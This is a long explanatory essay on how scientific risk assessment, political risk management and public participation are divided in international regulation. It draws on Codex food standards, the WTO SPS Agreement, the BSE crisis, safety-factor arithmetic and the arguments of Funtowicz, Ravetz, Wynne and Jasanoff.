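# Scientific expertise and public participation in international decisions about technological risk

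## Who decides about technological risks that cross borders

Some technologies put people at risk in countries that had no part in approving them. Fallout from a reactor can drift across borders, infected meat can be exported, and a company can offer an AI system to users almost anywhere on the day of its release. Governments have set up international bodies to deal with such risks, and for decades scholars, officials and judges have argued about how those bodies should divide the work among scientists, politicians and the public. They disagree about who should judge how large a risk is, who should decide whether to accept it, on whose behalf each should act, and whether the two tasks can really be separated.

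### The vocabulary

Food safety is a good place to learn the terms, because governments have written down there, in some detail, who does what.

Risk assessment means estimating what harm a technology could do, how likely the harm is and how severe. The Codex Alimentarius Commission (Codex), through which governments write international food standards, divides this work into four steps in its *Definitions for the Purposes of the Codex Alimentarius*. For a pesticide on apples, assessors first establish whether the chemical can harm people. Second, they work out how the harm varies with the dose, and third, they estimate how much of the chemical people swallow. Finally, they combine these results to estimate how often and how severely the pesticide will harm a population, and state how uncertain that estimate is.

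Risk management means deciding what to do about an assessed risk, including whether to accept it. A ministry that has the apple assessment might ban the pesticide, cap the residue on each kilogram of fruit, or do nothing. Its choice depends on the acceptable level of risk, which is the amount of risk a decision-maker is willing to allow. Trade lawyers call this the "appropriate level of protection". One government may tolerate one extra illness per million apple-eaters, while its neighbour tolerates none.

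Framing is the choice of which harms, causes and comparisons an assessment will examine. Assessors of a pesticide used on apples can examine only residues in the fruit, or they can also consider the health of orchard workers, the effects on bees and whether growers could manage without spraying. Both assessments might be scientifically faultless and still lead a ministry to opposite decisions.

Legitimacy can mean either a body's right to decide or the belief of those affected that it has that right, and writers often confuse the two. A food standards committee may hold a valid mandate from a hundred governments while shoppers who have never heard of it see no reason why it should decide what goes on their apples. Trust is the willingness to rely on a person or body whose work one cannot check, as when a shopper buys beef because the chief veterinary officer calls it safe. People may trust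 a laboratory without accepting its legitimacy, believing every measurement it publishes but denying that its staff have any right to decide what they eat.

### Why borders make the question harder

Inside a democracy, a regulator who misjudges a risk answers to ministers, who answer to voters, though this accountability is often weak. It fails across borders because the people who bear the consequences of a decision are often not the people to whom the decision-maker answers. A country that approves a pesticide exports residues on its fruit, while a country that bans it shuts out foreign growers who had no vote on the ban. In *International Law and the Legitimate Determination of Risk*, the Australian lawyer Peel (2007) argues that without outside constraints, national regulators, including democratic ones, are likely to give such outsiders too little weight.

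An international body could in principle take everyone's interests into account, but it has no electorate. Peel points out that it is hard even to define "the public" for a decision of the World Trade Organization (WTO), since there is no global constituency whose members could claim to be the ones affected. Campaign groups often offer to speak for that public, but critics ask whom the groups represent, above all in poorer countries. The lack of a clear public matters more when people stop believing experts. International bodies have fewer other ways than national governments to win acceptance for an unpopular risk decision, so a loss of faith in science hurts them more.

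Countries also fear different things. The standard example is genetically modified (GM) crops, where some governments want scientific evidence of a risk before anyone restricts a product and others want caution while the science remains uncertain. Europe itself has been divided, with several member states of the European Community banning particular GM crops after the Community's own scientific committees had found no present risk in them. Scientific authorities can also disagree with each other. *Risk Assessment in the European Food Safety Regulation* traces *Commission v France*, a case on British beef that the European Court of Justice decided in 2001, to a conflict between national and European scientific authorities. Gerold and Liberatore (2001), in *Democratising Expertise and Establishing Scientific Reference Systems*, warned that Europe-wide debates can deepen such divisions by encouraging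 distrust of "foreign" expertise.

The WTO Secretariat, in its introduction to the subject, describes two practical concerns. Each country wants food that is safe by the standards it considers appropriate, and each exporter wants to be sure that strict health rules abroad are not an excuse to protect local farmers.

### Three kinds of international body

Governments have set up three kinds of bodies to handle technological risks that cross borders, and each kind treats the division between expert and political questions differently.

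A scientific panel is an international group of experts who assess evidence for governments and have no power to make rules. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is the best known. In food safety, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO) jointly convene expert meetings, including one on pesticide residues. Such a panel can decide what the evidence supports and how firmly, but not how much risk is acceptable. Under the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Working Principles for Risk Analysis* (2003), the experts must report their uncertainties, assumptions and minority opinions, and the risk managers must then decide what the uncertainty means for the decision.

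For food, those managers are government delegates to the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a standard-setting body whose members are states. Experts on pesticide residues review toxicology and field trials and estimate a safe limit. The delegates then decide whether to adopt it as a maximum, in milligrams per kilogram, for food in international trade. The commission's *Procedural Manual* (2014) gives them two purposes, to protect consumers' health and to ensure fair practices in the food trade, which might conflict. The delegates can only make proposals and recommendations and cannot oblige any country to apply them. The recommendations still have some force, because WTO law presumes that a national food rule is lawful if it conforms to a Codex standard. When the evidence of a danger is real but incomplete, the delegates are supposed to consider something softer, such as a code of practice,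 instead of setting a standard.

Tribunals become involved last, and only when one state complains about another. The most important for this subject are the WTO's three-member dispute panels, which apply, among other treaties, the 1994 SPS Agreement on food safety and animal and plant health. The WTO also has an Appellate Body for legal questions, but in December 2019 it lost the quorum it needs to hear cases. A panel can rule that a country's restriction lacks sufficient scientific support or an adequate risk assessment. It cannot choose the country's acceptable level of risk, since WTO members keep the right to take the measures they need to protect life and health. It also cannot repeal a national law, so a government that loses may keep its rule and face trade retaliation.

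No international body can accept a risk on the world's behalf. Formally, panels assess, standard-setters recommend, tribunals review, and states decide, but in practice these roles overlap. A tribunal that defines what counts as an adequate assessment also partly determines which fears a country may act on, and a panel helps frame the issue when it chooses which studies to weigh, regardless of its mandate.

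### Who draws the line

Documents like the Codex principles present the science-politics boundary (the line between questions left to experts and questions left to political decision) as something that already exists and that officials only have to respect. Sociologists have studied it as something people make. Philosophers had long searched for the property that sets science apart, and Karl Popper proposed that a scientific theory must be open to refutation by evidence. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) instead asked how scientists draw the line in practice and what they gain by it. He used the term "boundary work" for the way scientists publicly credit science with selected qualities so that some rival activity falls outside it. Doing so helps them gain authority, advance their careers, exclude competitors, and protect their work from political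 interference.

The fullest example is John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who gave public lectures at the Royal Institution in London and wanted more money and standing for science. His rivals were the clergy and the engineers. The clergy claimed influence over natural events, and the government backed them by calling national prayers against cattle plague in 1865 and cholera in 1866. Tyndall favoured an experiment, never carried out, in which the nation would pray for a single hospital and someone would compare its death rates before and after. Engineers were rivals because many Britons believed that practical men had built the railways and telegraphs without help from scientists. In Gieryn's analysis, Tyndall therefore stressed that science was empirical and useful when he argued against religion, and that it was theoretical and pure when he argued against engineering.

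Later scholars applied the idea to scientists who advise governments. In that setting, the boundary between science and politics determines who makes the final decision, and politicians try to shift it as much as scientists do. Jasanoff (2005), in *Judgment Under Siege*, gives the example of President George W. Bush, who described the funding of embryonic stem-cell research as a matter of ethics and therefore one for elected politicians to decide. A minister can also call a decision scientific and let the experts take the blame for it. Gerold and Liberatore reported that expertise loses credibility when it seems to serve as a "legitimating device" for choices politicians have already made. The incentives are even clearer in disputes between countries. An importing government benefits from calling its ban a value judgement, because foreign scientists then have no grounds to challenge it, while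 the exporting country benefits from calling the ban bad science.

The line between scientific and political questions is not arbitrary just because people have an interest in where it is drawn, and someone with such an interest may still be right about where it belongs. But when someone calls a question purely scientific or purely political, there is reason to ask what they stand to gain.

### The BSE crisis

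Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease"), a fatal brain disease, did more than any other case to bring these questions to European governments. It became an epidemic among British cattle because their feed contained protein recycled from other animals. The British government thought the danger to people was remote and set out to reassure them. On 20 March 1996 it announced that the disease had probably passed to humans as a new variant of the fatal Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. By October 2000, when an official inquiry under the judge Lord Phillips reported, more than 80 people had died or were apparently dying of it, most of them young.

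The BSE Inquiry's *Findings and Conclusions* (2000) cleared the government of lying. Ministers had believed what they said, had taken sensible precautions in case they were wrong, and had sought and followed independent scientific advice. But they had not told the public, or even the people who had to enforce the precautions, that a risk to humans was possible. The inquiry called the campaign of reassurance a mistake and recorded that people felt betrayed when the truth came out. It also found that ministers had sometimes waited for expert advice on decisions they could have made faster and better themselves. According to The Independent's *Public misled over BSE*, the inquiry found that advisers had repeatedly watered down their assessments of the risk to avoid causing alarm, which meant that a political concern had influenced their scientific estimates.

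A House of Lords committee had reached a broader diagnosis a few months earlier in its report *Science and Society*. BSE was one of the report's prompts. Lord Jenkin, who led the work, listed the others at a meeting of the Foundation for Science and Technology (2000): the row over GM organisms, the fight over Brent Spar (an oil storage buoy that Shell had planned to sink in the Atlantic), and a survey on biotechnology that showed mistrust of scientists and regulators. Presenting the report to the House of Lords (2001), Jenkin said that the British had a large appetite for popular science and valued technology, yet many of them doubted what scientists told them. The committee called this "a crisis of trust". It thought that people who seem hostile to science are often objecting to officials who treat an issue as purely scientific and so shut out legitimate concerns of other kinds. It recommended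 dialogue in place of one-way instruction, and a presumption that regulators would work in the open.

The government accepted nearly all of the Lords report's 26 recommendations, but people disagree about how much changed. UKRI's *Science and society 20 years on* described the report as widely credited with a shift towards public engagement, while experts who spoke to Research Professional News for *Twenty years after influential Lords report* complained that institutions were still ignoring its advice.

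BSE crossed borders and called for decisions in Brussels as well as in national capitals. In 2001 a working group of European Commission officials, led by Gerold with Liberatore as rapporteur, reviewed how the Commission had handled the disease. The Commission had relied first on its own staff and then on an expert committee with no formal procedures for independence or transparency. The group wanted to "democratise" expertise, which Gerold and Liberatore took to mean due process in how officials choose, use and publish expert advice, not majority voting in science. They asked for open meetings, a public trail from the advice to the decision, citizens' juries, and review by people with practical or local knowledge, so that the results would be "socially robust", or able to stand up outside the laboratory as well as in it. In its White Paper on governance that July, the European Commission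 conceded that food crises had undermined confidence in expert-based policy, and that it was often unclear whether experts or politicians were deciding.

In response to the crisis, European reformers wanted more distance between the scientists who assess a risk and the officials who manage it, and they proposed a European Food Authority partly for that purpose. They also wanted the public much closer to the scientists, which is in some tension with the first aim.

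### Four positions and three disputes

Four positions have come out of this history, though many writers borrow from more than one. Supporters of separation want independent experts to estimate the risk and political authorities then to decide whether to accept it. Supporters of open assessment believe that people outside the expert group should help choose the questions and should scrutinise the answers. Supporters of national decision believe that international bodies should generally accept each country's own judgement of a risk. A fourth group would vary the roles of experts, the public and international reviewers according to how certain the science is and how far people agree on what to protect.

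They disagree on three questions:

- Can anyone separate the facts about a risk from the values that go into judging it?
- Does public participation improve decisions about risk?
- Where does an international body's legitimacy come from, if no electorate stands behind it?

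## The case for separating scientific assessment from political choice

Supporters of separation argue that scientists and politicians are competent to answer different questions. Toxicologists can find out how many rats develop tumours at a given dose, and no vote by ministers will change the answer. But toxicologists have no special claim to decide how many human illnesses are worth accepting for cheaper apples. That decision leaves some people better off and others worse off, so it should belong to someone voters can remove from office. *Science, democracy, and the terms of engagement*, a June 2026 essay in the Swiss research magazine Horizons, makes the same point about recent politics, arguing that leaders who tell citizens to "follow the science" on a policy question give science no extra authority and can damage public trust in it. Separation is also meant to stop ministers from pressing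 scientists for convenient estimates and to stop scientists from presenting their own preferences to voters as findings.

### The Red Book

The classic statement of this view comes from the United States. Congress passed many new laws on environmental and workplace health in the 1970s, as laboratories learned to detect chemicals at ever lower concentrations. Regulators had thousands of suspect substances to assess and very little evidence about most of them. Fewer than 30 agents were definitely linked to cancer in people, while some 1,500 had reportedly caused it in animals. Decisions on saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde led to bitter disputes, and some critics suspected that agencies were bending the science to fit their policies. Congress wanted to know whether a separate organisation should take over the assessments.

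The National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually called the Red Book, defined risk assessment and risk management much as the field still does. It also set out the four steps of assessment that Codex later adopted for food. The Council's successor report, *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), credited it with being the first to codify those steps. The Red Book mainly recommended that agencies keep "a clear conceptual distinction" between assessing a risk and considering what to do about it. It also recommended that assessors write down their assessment and explain their choice of methods, and that independent scientists review it.

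However, the committee rejected the separate organisation. It thought the basic problem was a shortage of data, which moving staff to another office would not solve. It also expected assessors outside the agencies to be slower to answer regulators' questions. When the committee compared four federal agencies with different arrangements, it found no clear advantage in any arrangement.

People often cite the Red Book for a stricter separation than it proposed. D. Warner North, who had served on its committee, complained about this at a workshop reported in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993). He said that the committee had advocated distinction, not separation, and that practice had arguably gone too far in keeping scientists and officials apart. The version of the view that is easiest to defend therefore requires only that an outsider can tell which statements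 are estimates and which are decisions. Scientists and officials can still work in the same building and talk every day.

### From Washington to world trade law

The Codex Alimentarius Commission used stronger language in its 2003 working principles, which call for a "functional separation" of assessment and management. The separation is meant to protect the scientific integrity of the assessment, avoid confusion about who does what, and reduce conflicts of interest. Experts must declare their interests publicly, and those who select them must look for independence as well as knowledge. But the commission also called interaction between assessors and managers essential. Managers are supposed to give the experts a clear mandate, and may ask them how the risk would change under different policies. The commission's *Working Principles for Risk Analysis for Food Safety for Application by Governments*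 (2007) offered national authorities similar guidance.

By then governments had already written a version of the distinction into a binding treaty, the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, or SPS Agreement. The treaty never uses the term "risk management", but it requires the risk assessment to be scientific and leaves the "appropriate level of protection" to the country taking the measure. The Canon Institute for Global Studies' *Did Tokyo lose to Seoul in the WTO's ruling* (2019) explains that a country may even aim for zero risk. The country needs scientific evidence for the measure it uses, but not for the aim itself.

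Suppose a country bans imported apples that carry any trace of a certain pesticide. Four provisions matter most.

- Article 2.2 allows the ban only as far as it is necessary to protect health. The ban must rest on scientific principles, and the government may not keep it without sufficient scientific evidence.
- Article 3 tells countries to base their rules on international standards where these exist, which for pesticide residues means Codex limits. A country may be stricter if it has a scientific justification, or if the level of protection it has chosen requires a stricter rule, but it must then still comply with Article 5.
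- Article 5.1 requires an assessment of the risk, suited to the circumstances, that takes account of methods developed by international organisations. For a pesticide in food this means evaluating its potential to harm people's health.
- Article 5.7 covers cases where the evidence is insufficient. The country may act provisionally on what it does know, but it must look for better information and review the ban within a reasonable time.

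Two other rules limit the political choice. Under Article 5.5, a country may not make arbitrary distinctions between the levels of protection it applies in different situations if the result is discrimination or a hidden trade barrier. Under Article 5.6, it may not use a ban if a reasonably available alternative would give the same protection and restrict trade significantly less. A government can therefore be as cautious as it likes about pesticides, but it will have trouble justifying caution that applies only to foreign ones. Much depends on how much evidence counts as "sufficient". The treaty does not define this, so WTO tribunals have had to work it out case by case.

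### What governments gain from separation

The first benefit is that governments can agree on what a chemical does even if they disagree about how cautious to be. Suppose an assessment finds that a contaminant kills one person in a million among those who swallow 1 milligram a day, and that the risk rises in proportion to the dose. A country that accepts one death in 10,000 can then allow 100 milligrams a day, while a country that accepts only one in 100 million must set its limit at 0.01 milligrams. The limits differ by a factor of 10,000, but both are based on the same assessment, and an exporter can check that each follows from the country's stated aim. *Scientific rationality and risk in international law* (Peel, 2011) attributes the appeal of science in international law to this perception that it is objective and applies everywhere. No religion or national tradition could give more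 than 160 trading partners such a shared basis for their rules.

The second benefit of the separation is that it makes protectionism easier to detect. As trade negotiations brought tariffs down, governments under pressure from farmers had more reason to use health rules to restrict imports. An honest safety rule and a disguised trade barrier can look identical because both block imports. A tribunal cannot know a minister's motives, but it can ask for the evidence behind a rule. Prévost, in *Disciplining Health Regulations through the World Trade Organization's Agreement*, connects this to the rule of law, because the treaty's requirements protect traders against arbitrary and discriminatory treatment.

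However, a government that sincerely fears a new technology but cannot yet produce the studies will fail the test, just as a protectionist government would, unless Article 5.7 applies. A protectionist government may pass if the pesticide really is dangerous, so the treaty also needs its rules on consistency and less restrictive alternatives.

Numbers can also correct mistaken fears. In *Risk and Reason*, the American legal scholar Sunstein (2002) argues that governments often respond to temporary fears and swing between "hysteria and neglect", causing unnecessary illness and death. People judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, so a heavily reported accident seems more likely to happen again than it is. They pick up beliefs from their neighbours, or keep quiet about their doubts to avoid disapproval, and the fear spreads without any new evidence. Sunstein applies this to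 Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State notorious for buried chemical waste. According to a critical review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Sunstein considers it unproven that the contamination ever posed a significant risk to anyone.

Sunstein proposes measuring risks and then comparing the costs and benefits of every regulation. If a minister learns that one rule would prevent two deaths a year and another would prevent two hundred for the same money, the minister can still choose the first, but will have to defend that choice in public. Measuring risks can also reveal dangers that a policy creates, as when a ban on one pesticide leads growers to use a worse one. Peel places Sunstein among those who think accountability depends as much on using science to constrain politics as on political control of science.

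Part of Sunstein's argument goes beyond separation. Cost-benefit analysis is a method of choosing, so it belongs to risk management, and a supporter of separation could leave ministers free to ignore it. People can also disagree with the experts without being mistaken about the numbers. Someone who knows the death rates may still mind a risk imposed by a factory more than an equal risk from skiing. The governments that wrote the SPS Agreement accepted that distinction in Article 5.5, which requires them to take account of the "exceptional character" of risks that people run voluntarily. Sunstein gives a good reason to have people who are not frightened of a risk measure its size, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how much it matters.

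The last argument is about the experts' own standing. Governments follow an international scientific panel's advice only if they choose to. The political scientist Haas (2018), in *Preserving the Epistemic Authority of Science in World Politics*, argues that they defer because they believe the source is competent and impartial, and that impartiality is measured by independence from the states that sponsor it. This authority is also limited to a scientist's own subject. Haas mentions the chemist Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate whose campaign for vitamin C failed because it was well outside the work that had made his reputation.

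Haas warns that opponents of a scientific finding gain when they can move the argument from facts to norms and interests, where experts have no special authority. A panel that declares a pesticide "acceptable" makes this easier. Anyone who dislikes the verdict can accuse the panel of playing politics, and may then dismiss its toxicology as well. The damage can also start in the assessment itself, as it did when advisers on BSE softened their estimates to avoid alarm.

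Haas lists independence as one of several criteria for legitimate science, but concedes that there is very little empirical research on what makes science legitimate at the global level. The argument therefore rests mostly on theory. Keeping scientists out of politics may be necessary for their authority, but some evidence suggests it is not enough. The Horizons essay reports research in several European democracies in which citizens valued experts' independence and credentials, yet disapproved of their involvement in policy when it went against the citizens' own interests and values.

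### Three milligrams a day

All four arguments assume that an assessment contains only facts, or at least that anyone can tell where the facts stop. A simple calculation of a kind regulators routinely perform shows how hard it is to tell.

Suppose scientists feed a food additive to rats at several doses, and the highest dose at which they see no harm is 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. Assessors divide that dose by a safety factor to set a lower limit for people. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often uses a factor of 100, which gives 0.05 milligrams per kilogram per day. Toxicologists call this limit the acceptable daily intake. A 60-kilogram adult could therefore eat 3 milligrams a day for life.

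| Step | Figure | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Highest dose with no harm seen in rats | 5 mg per kg per day | Measurement, after choices about the study |
| Safety factor | 100 | Choice |
| Acceptable daily intake | 0.05 mg per kg per day | Arithmetic |
| Body weight | 60 kg | Choice of a reference adult |
| Daily limit | 3 mg | Arithmetic |

Even the first row involves judgment as well as measurement. A book from the National Academies Press describes how the FDA takes its figure from the most sensitive, longest and most relevant animal study. Someone has to judge which study is relevant and which changes in a rat count as harm. The figure also depends on which doses the scientists chose. If the next dose up was 25 milligrams, harm might begin at 6 or at 24. And whether they see harm depends on how many animals they use. If none of 50 rats falls ill, the true rate of illness at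 that dose could still be nearly 6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

These are mostly judgements about evidence, which other toxicologists can criticise on scientific grounds. The factor of 100 is different. Dourson and Stara (1983), who reviewed its history, found that earlier writers had defended it for somewhat different reasons. These included that some people are more sensitive than others, that a few dozen animals are a poor guide to millions of consumers, that it is hard to estimate what people eat, and that chemicals in the diet might reinforce each other. Some toxicologists later suggested reading the 100 as two factors of 10, one for the difference between animals and people and one for the differences among people.

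Research can measure those differences, but no experiment can show how large a margin to require when the measurements are missing. Multiplying ten by ten looks more like a convention than a scientific finding. The choice of factor can also decide whether an additive passes. If the heaviest consumers of the additive take in 2 milligrams a day, a factor of 100 keeps them under the limit of 3 milligrams. A factor of 200 lowers the limit to 1.5 milligrams, and the additive fails on the same rat data and consumer diets.

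Critics of separation therefore object that the factor is a value judgement within the assessment. Deciding how much margin is enough means deciding what risk is acceptable, which the theory reserves for politicians. The objection also weakens the common-language argument. A government cannot tell from the figure of 3 milligrams how many people would fall ill at that level, or at 6 milligrams. In the earlier example of the contaminant, each country could work out its own limit from a shared estimate of deaths. Here a more cautious country has no such estimate, because the assessors have already built their own caution into the number.

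Assessors can try to avoid this by estimating the probability of harm at each dose, but that also requires choices. They must extrapolate the effects of small doses from those of the large doses given to animals, and several mathematical models may fit the same data. The Red Book cites a study of a nitrosamine, a cancer-causing chemical, in which scientists used three models to calculate the dose that would cause cancer in one rat in a million. They got 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion, a 90-fold range. Converting doses from animals to people can change the calculated risk by a further factor of up to 35.

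The National Research Council committee acknowledged that policy considerations "inevitably affect, and perhaps determine" some of the choices assessors make. It also recognised that scientists may not notice this influence. A toxicologist who relies on the most sensitive strain of rat may consider this good scientific judgement, while an official sees the same decision as a preference for caution. Peel makes a similar point about international disputes, where the facts about an uncertain risk can easily "bleed" into judgements about whether it is acceptable.

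### Settling the choices in advance

Supporters of separation reasonably reply that officials can settle such choices openly before the assessment begins. The Red Book called these choices "risk assessment policy" and proposed that all federal agencies follow common guidelines, drafted by an independent scientific board. The Codex Alimentarius Commission kept the term but assigned the task to risk managers, who are supposed to set the policy in consultation with risk assessors and all other interested parties. A safety factor of 100 is then a political decision that scientists only apply, and people who think it too low know which officials are responsible.

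The Red Book distinguished between an agency that makes cautious assumptions about every chemical, which is a consistent policy people can argue about, and one that rigs the result by making them only about chemicals it already wants to ban. Officials lose most of their opportunity to rig the result if they set the safety factor before they know which pesticide they will be assessing. This also limits bias between countries, because a government that applies a factor of 1,000 to an additive used mainly abroad and 100 to a similar one used at home will have to explain the difference.

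But supporters who make this reply give up the claim that assessment is free of values. They defend a distinction between choices that officials make in advance for a whole class of risks and choices they make about a particular case. This distinction is useful, and probably the best that separation can offer, but it is weaker than the clean division between facts and values that many supporters describe.

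Separation also works better for some risks than for others. Toxicologists have tested so many additives in similar ways that they know which judgements they will have to make. Even so, the Red Book committee counted 38 points of judgement in just the first two steps of a cancer assessment, and warned that its list was incomplete. For an unfamiliar technology, nobody can list most of these points beforehand. If the uncertainty is deep enough, greater openness will show people where values enter the assessment but will not remove them.

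Rules fixed in advance can also stay in use after the reasons for them no longer hold. The American guidelines let assessors depart from the standard assumptions when they had better evidence about a particular chemical, but North said in 1993 that they rarely did. Assessors who keep to the standard assumptions avoid accusations of bias, even when those assumptions are wrong.

A further difficulty arises internationally because an expert committee that serves every government has to work with one policy. A country that would have preferred a factor of 1,000 receives advice based on a factor of 100. Article 3 of the SPS Agreement allows it to set a stricter limit, but it may then need its own risk assessment, which a poor country can struggle to produce. It can also argue for a different policy when Codex sets one. The commission's principles call for consumers, industry and academics to be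 involved in that consultation, but do not specify how an orchard worker or a shopper would take part.

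## The case for opening expert assessment to the public

Under a system of separation, an orchard worker who wants a say in a pesticide assessment can lobby only the officials who set the assessment policy beforehand or the ministers who decide afterwards. Supporters of open assessment would also let the worker take part while the scientists are choosing their questions and assumptions. Their argument begins with what governments ask scientists to do, so it doesn't depend on scientists being biased or careless.

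### From expert judgement to a public claim

Governments often ask scientists questions that no single science can answer. A toxicologist can report what a new fungicide did to 50 rats, but a ministry needs to know whether growers can safely spray it on apples for the next twenty years. That also depends on soil, weather, bees and whether workers keep their gloves on in hot weather. Jasanoff argues that scientists who answer such questions are judging matters within "nobody's precise disciplinary competence". Other toxicologists can check the rat data, but no group of peers is qualified to check the whole judgement. Jasanoff concludes that experts who exercise judgement on the public's behalf should be accountable to it.

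Because the evidence is incomplete, the advisers have to make choices, and some of these depend on value judgments, such as the choice of a safety factor of 100. People outside the expert group therefore have a claim to take part while the assessors are still deciding what to examine. If the assessors never consider orchard workers, their report to ministers will omit them, and a public consultation on that report will come too late.

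Someone who favours separation can accept almost all of this and still reply that officials should make the value choices in advance, as Codex proposes. Supporters of open assessment answer that officials cannot settle choices nobody has foreseen, so with an unfamiliar technology the scientists end up making them alone, on behalf of people who never agreed to run the risk. They also argue that outsiders know things the experts do not.

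These two answers would bring different people into the assessment. Everyone exposed to a risk has a right to object to it, but only some of them know anything about it that a toxicologist doesn't. Writers who favor public participation often shift from one answer to the other, and have drawn some of their sharpest criticism for it.

### Post-normal science

The best-known version of the argument relies mainly on what outsiders know. Funtowicz and Ravetz (1993), in *Science for the Post-Normal Age*, sort problems by how uncertain the science is and how much is at stake in the decision. When both are low, standard routines work, and they call this applied science. In the middle range, a problem needs the judgement of a professional such as a surgeon or an engineer, and two good engineers may reach different conclusions about the same chemical plant. When either is high, Funtowicz and Ravetz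 call it post-normal science. The name plays on "normal science", the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term for routine puzzle-solving between scientific revolutions.

In a typical post-normal problem, "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent". Funtowicz and Ravetz give the example of rising seas, where a harbour city may have to start rebuilding and moving people long before anyone knows how high the water will rise.

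Funtowicz and Ravetz want more people involved for the sake of quality control. In basic research, fellow specialists referee each other's papers. In applied science, users also judge the results, and a consultant's clients judge the advice even though they lack the consultant's training. Funtowicz and Ravetz would extend this role to an "extended peer community" of everyone with a stake in the issue. People who live with pollution notice its symptoms early and have a strong reason to test official reassurances, so they can do some of the work that referees do elsewhere. They also bring "extended facts", which include anecdotes, informal surveys and leaked official information.

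Funtowicz and Ravetz use Lyme disease as an example. Local residents noticed a pattern in some vague symptoms that doctors had missed, and medical researchers then used ordinary methods to identify the cause, a previously unknown infection carried by ticks. The case is a good reason to listen to residents early, but it isn't enough to support Funtowicz and Ravetz's broader claim that everyone with a stake can judge the quality of the evidence.

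Funtowicz and Ravetz acknowledged that some campaigners regard scientists as hired guns and that others will ignore any evidence against their case. They replied that traditional science has always included such people, and that a shared commitment to integrity has still maintained standards. But scientists learn that commitment over years of training, and it is unclear how growers, campaigners and chemical companies who meet to discuss one pesticide would acquire it. The paper also suggests complementary medicine as a "type-case" for post-normal science, which does not help its argument. In *Post-Normal Science and the complexity of transitions towards sustainability*, Ravetz (2006) later wrote that the theory was approaching obsolescence and that the legitimacy of the extended peer community still had to be established.

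### Ignorance and indeterminacy

The British sociologist Wynne (2019), in *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding, and Practising, the Precautionary Principle*, starts from the ways in which experts can fail to know something. The classification goes back to a 1992 paper, *Uncertainty and environmental learning*. Applied to a fungicide, it looks like this:

- **Risk.** Assessors know the possible harms and their probabilities. They know, say, that one sprayer in 200 will get a rash.
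- **Uncertainty.** They know that the fungicide might weaken bees, but not how likely this is.
- **Ignorance.** They are unaware of some important harm, so they cannot even ask about it.
- **Indeterminacy.** What happens depends on conditions that nobody fully controls, and the scientists may have forgotten that their results assumed them. A safety study may hold only for workers in protective suits.
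- **Ambiguity.** People disagree about what the issue is. The toxicologists may be thinking about residues while the villagers worry that big growers will buy out small ones.

Wynne complains that officials reduce all of these to the first and treat anything left over as a gap that more research will soon fill.

Wynne's example of ignorance is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The people who assessed and approved them in the 1960s did not know that the gases would reach the stratosphere, or how they would react there. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer, which protects people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. According to Wynne, NASA's satellites had missed the hole because the agency had programmed its software to treat such large changes as false data.

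The public probably could not have identified the danger of chlorofluorocarbons to the ozone layer in the 1960s, since nobody yet knew the chemistry. Two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, worked it out in 1974. Such ignorance alone justifies caution and monitoring, but Wynne argues that it is also a reason to involve the public. If nobody can rule out surprises or estimate their size, it makes sense to ask what a technology is for, who will benefit and whether something else could meet the same need. People can reasonably disagree about whether a benefit is worth an unknown danger, and toxicologists have no special authority on that.

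Advisers do not always accept that unknown risks are worth discussing. Wynne quotes an exchange from a public meeting in London in 2001. A member of a government commission on biotechnology asked the chair of the committee on releases of GM organisms whether people could reasonably worry about "unknown unknowns". The chair asked which unknowns. The commission member replied that nobody could specify them in advance, and asked whether the committee should at least warn ministers that they might exist. The chair refused to proceed on "imaginings from some fevered brow". The warning would have been true, and ministers could have used it. The chair did have a point, because a regulator who blocked every product for fear of unspecified surprises would never approve anything.

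Wynne mainly proposes slowing down and keeping alternatives available. Surprises are more likely when companies hurry an immature science to market, so Wynne would open the speed of innovation to public debate. Wynne would also have governments support several technologies for the same purpose, in case one goes wrong, and assess each only alongside the others. Norway's Gene Technology Act is the only law Wynne knows of that deals with benefits in anything like this way. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, drawn from many historical cases, also put responding to ignorance first.

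Indeterminacy gives outsiders a more direct role, since they may know about conditions that scientists have left out. The standard example comes from Wynne's own fieldwork. In 1986 rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl reactor on the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. The government restricted the sale of sheep and expected the problem to pass in about three weeks. Its scientists were relying on their knowledge of clay soils, which bind caesium, but the grass on the peaty hills kept absorbing it, and some restrictions lasted until 2012. When scientists penned sheep on treated ground for an experiment, the farmers, who knew the hills and the animals, warned that hill sheep would lose condition in pens and spoil the results. The scientists later abandoned the experiment.

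### Jasanoff's four questions

In *Technologies of Humility*, Jasanoff (2003) turned similar concerns into a set of questions. Jasanoff argues that governments have spent decades refining "technologies of hubris", predictive methods such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis. People who use these methods tend to neglect whatever they cannot measure. The methods' technical language excludes people who do not understand it and hides the judgements behind the numbers. The methods also cope poorly with challenges to their starting assumptions. For instance, toxicologists have kept getting better at testing one chemical at a time, though people are exposed to many at once.

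Jasanoff wants to supplement predictive methods with "technologies of humility", meaning institutions and habits of thought for dealing with what nobody can predict. These would direct attention to framing, vulnerability, distribution and learning.

Framing raises the question of purpose, and Jasanoff's earlier essay in Issues in Science and Technology, *The Dilemma of Environmental Democracy*, shows how much can depend on the answer. A New York power company planned a plant at Storm King Mountain on the Hudson River, and its cooling system threatened the striped bass. Scientists for the company and for the Atomic Energy Commission built rival models of the long-term effect on the fish, and neither side could prove the other's assumptions wrong. They reached roughly similar conclusions only after the parties turned to short-term damage, which they could observe. The new question ended the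 dispute by setting aside the long-term harm that had started it. People who cared most about the state of the river in fifty years had good reason to want a say in that change.

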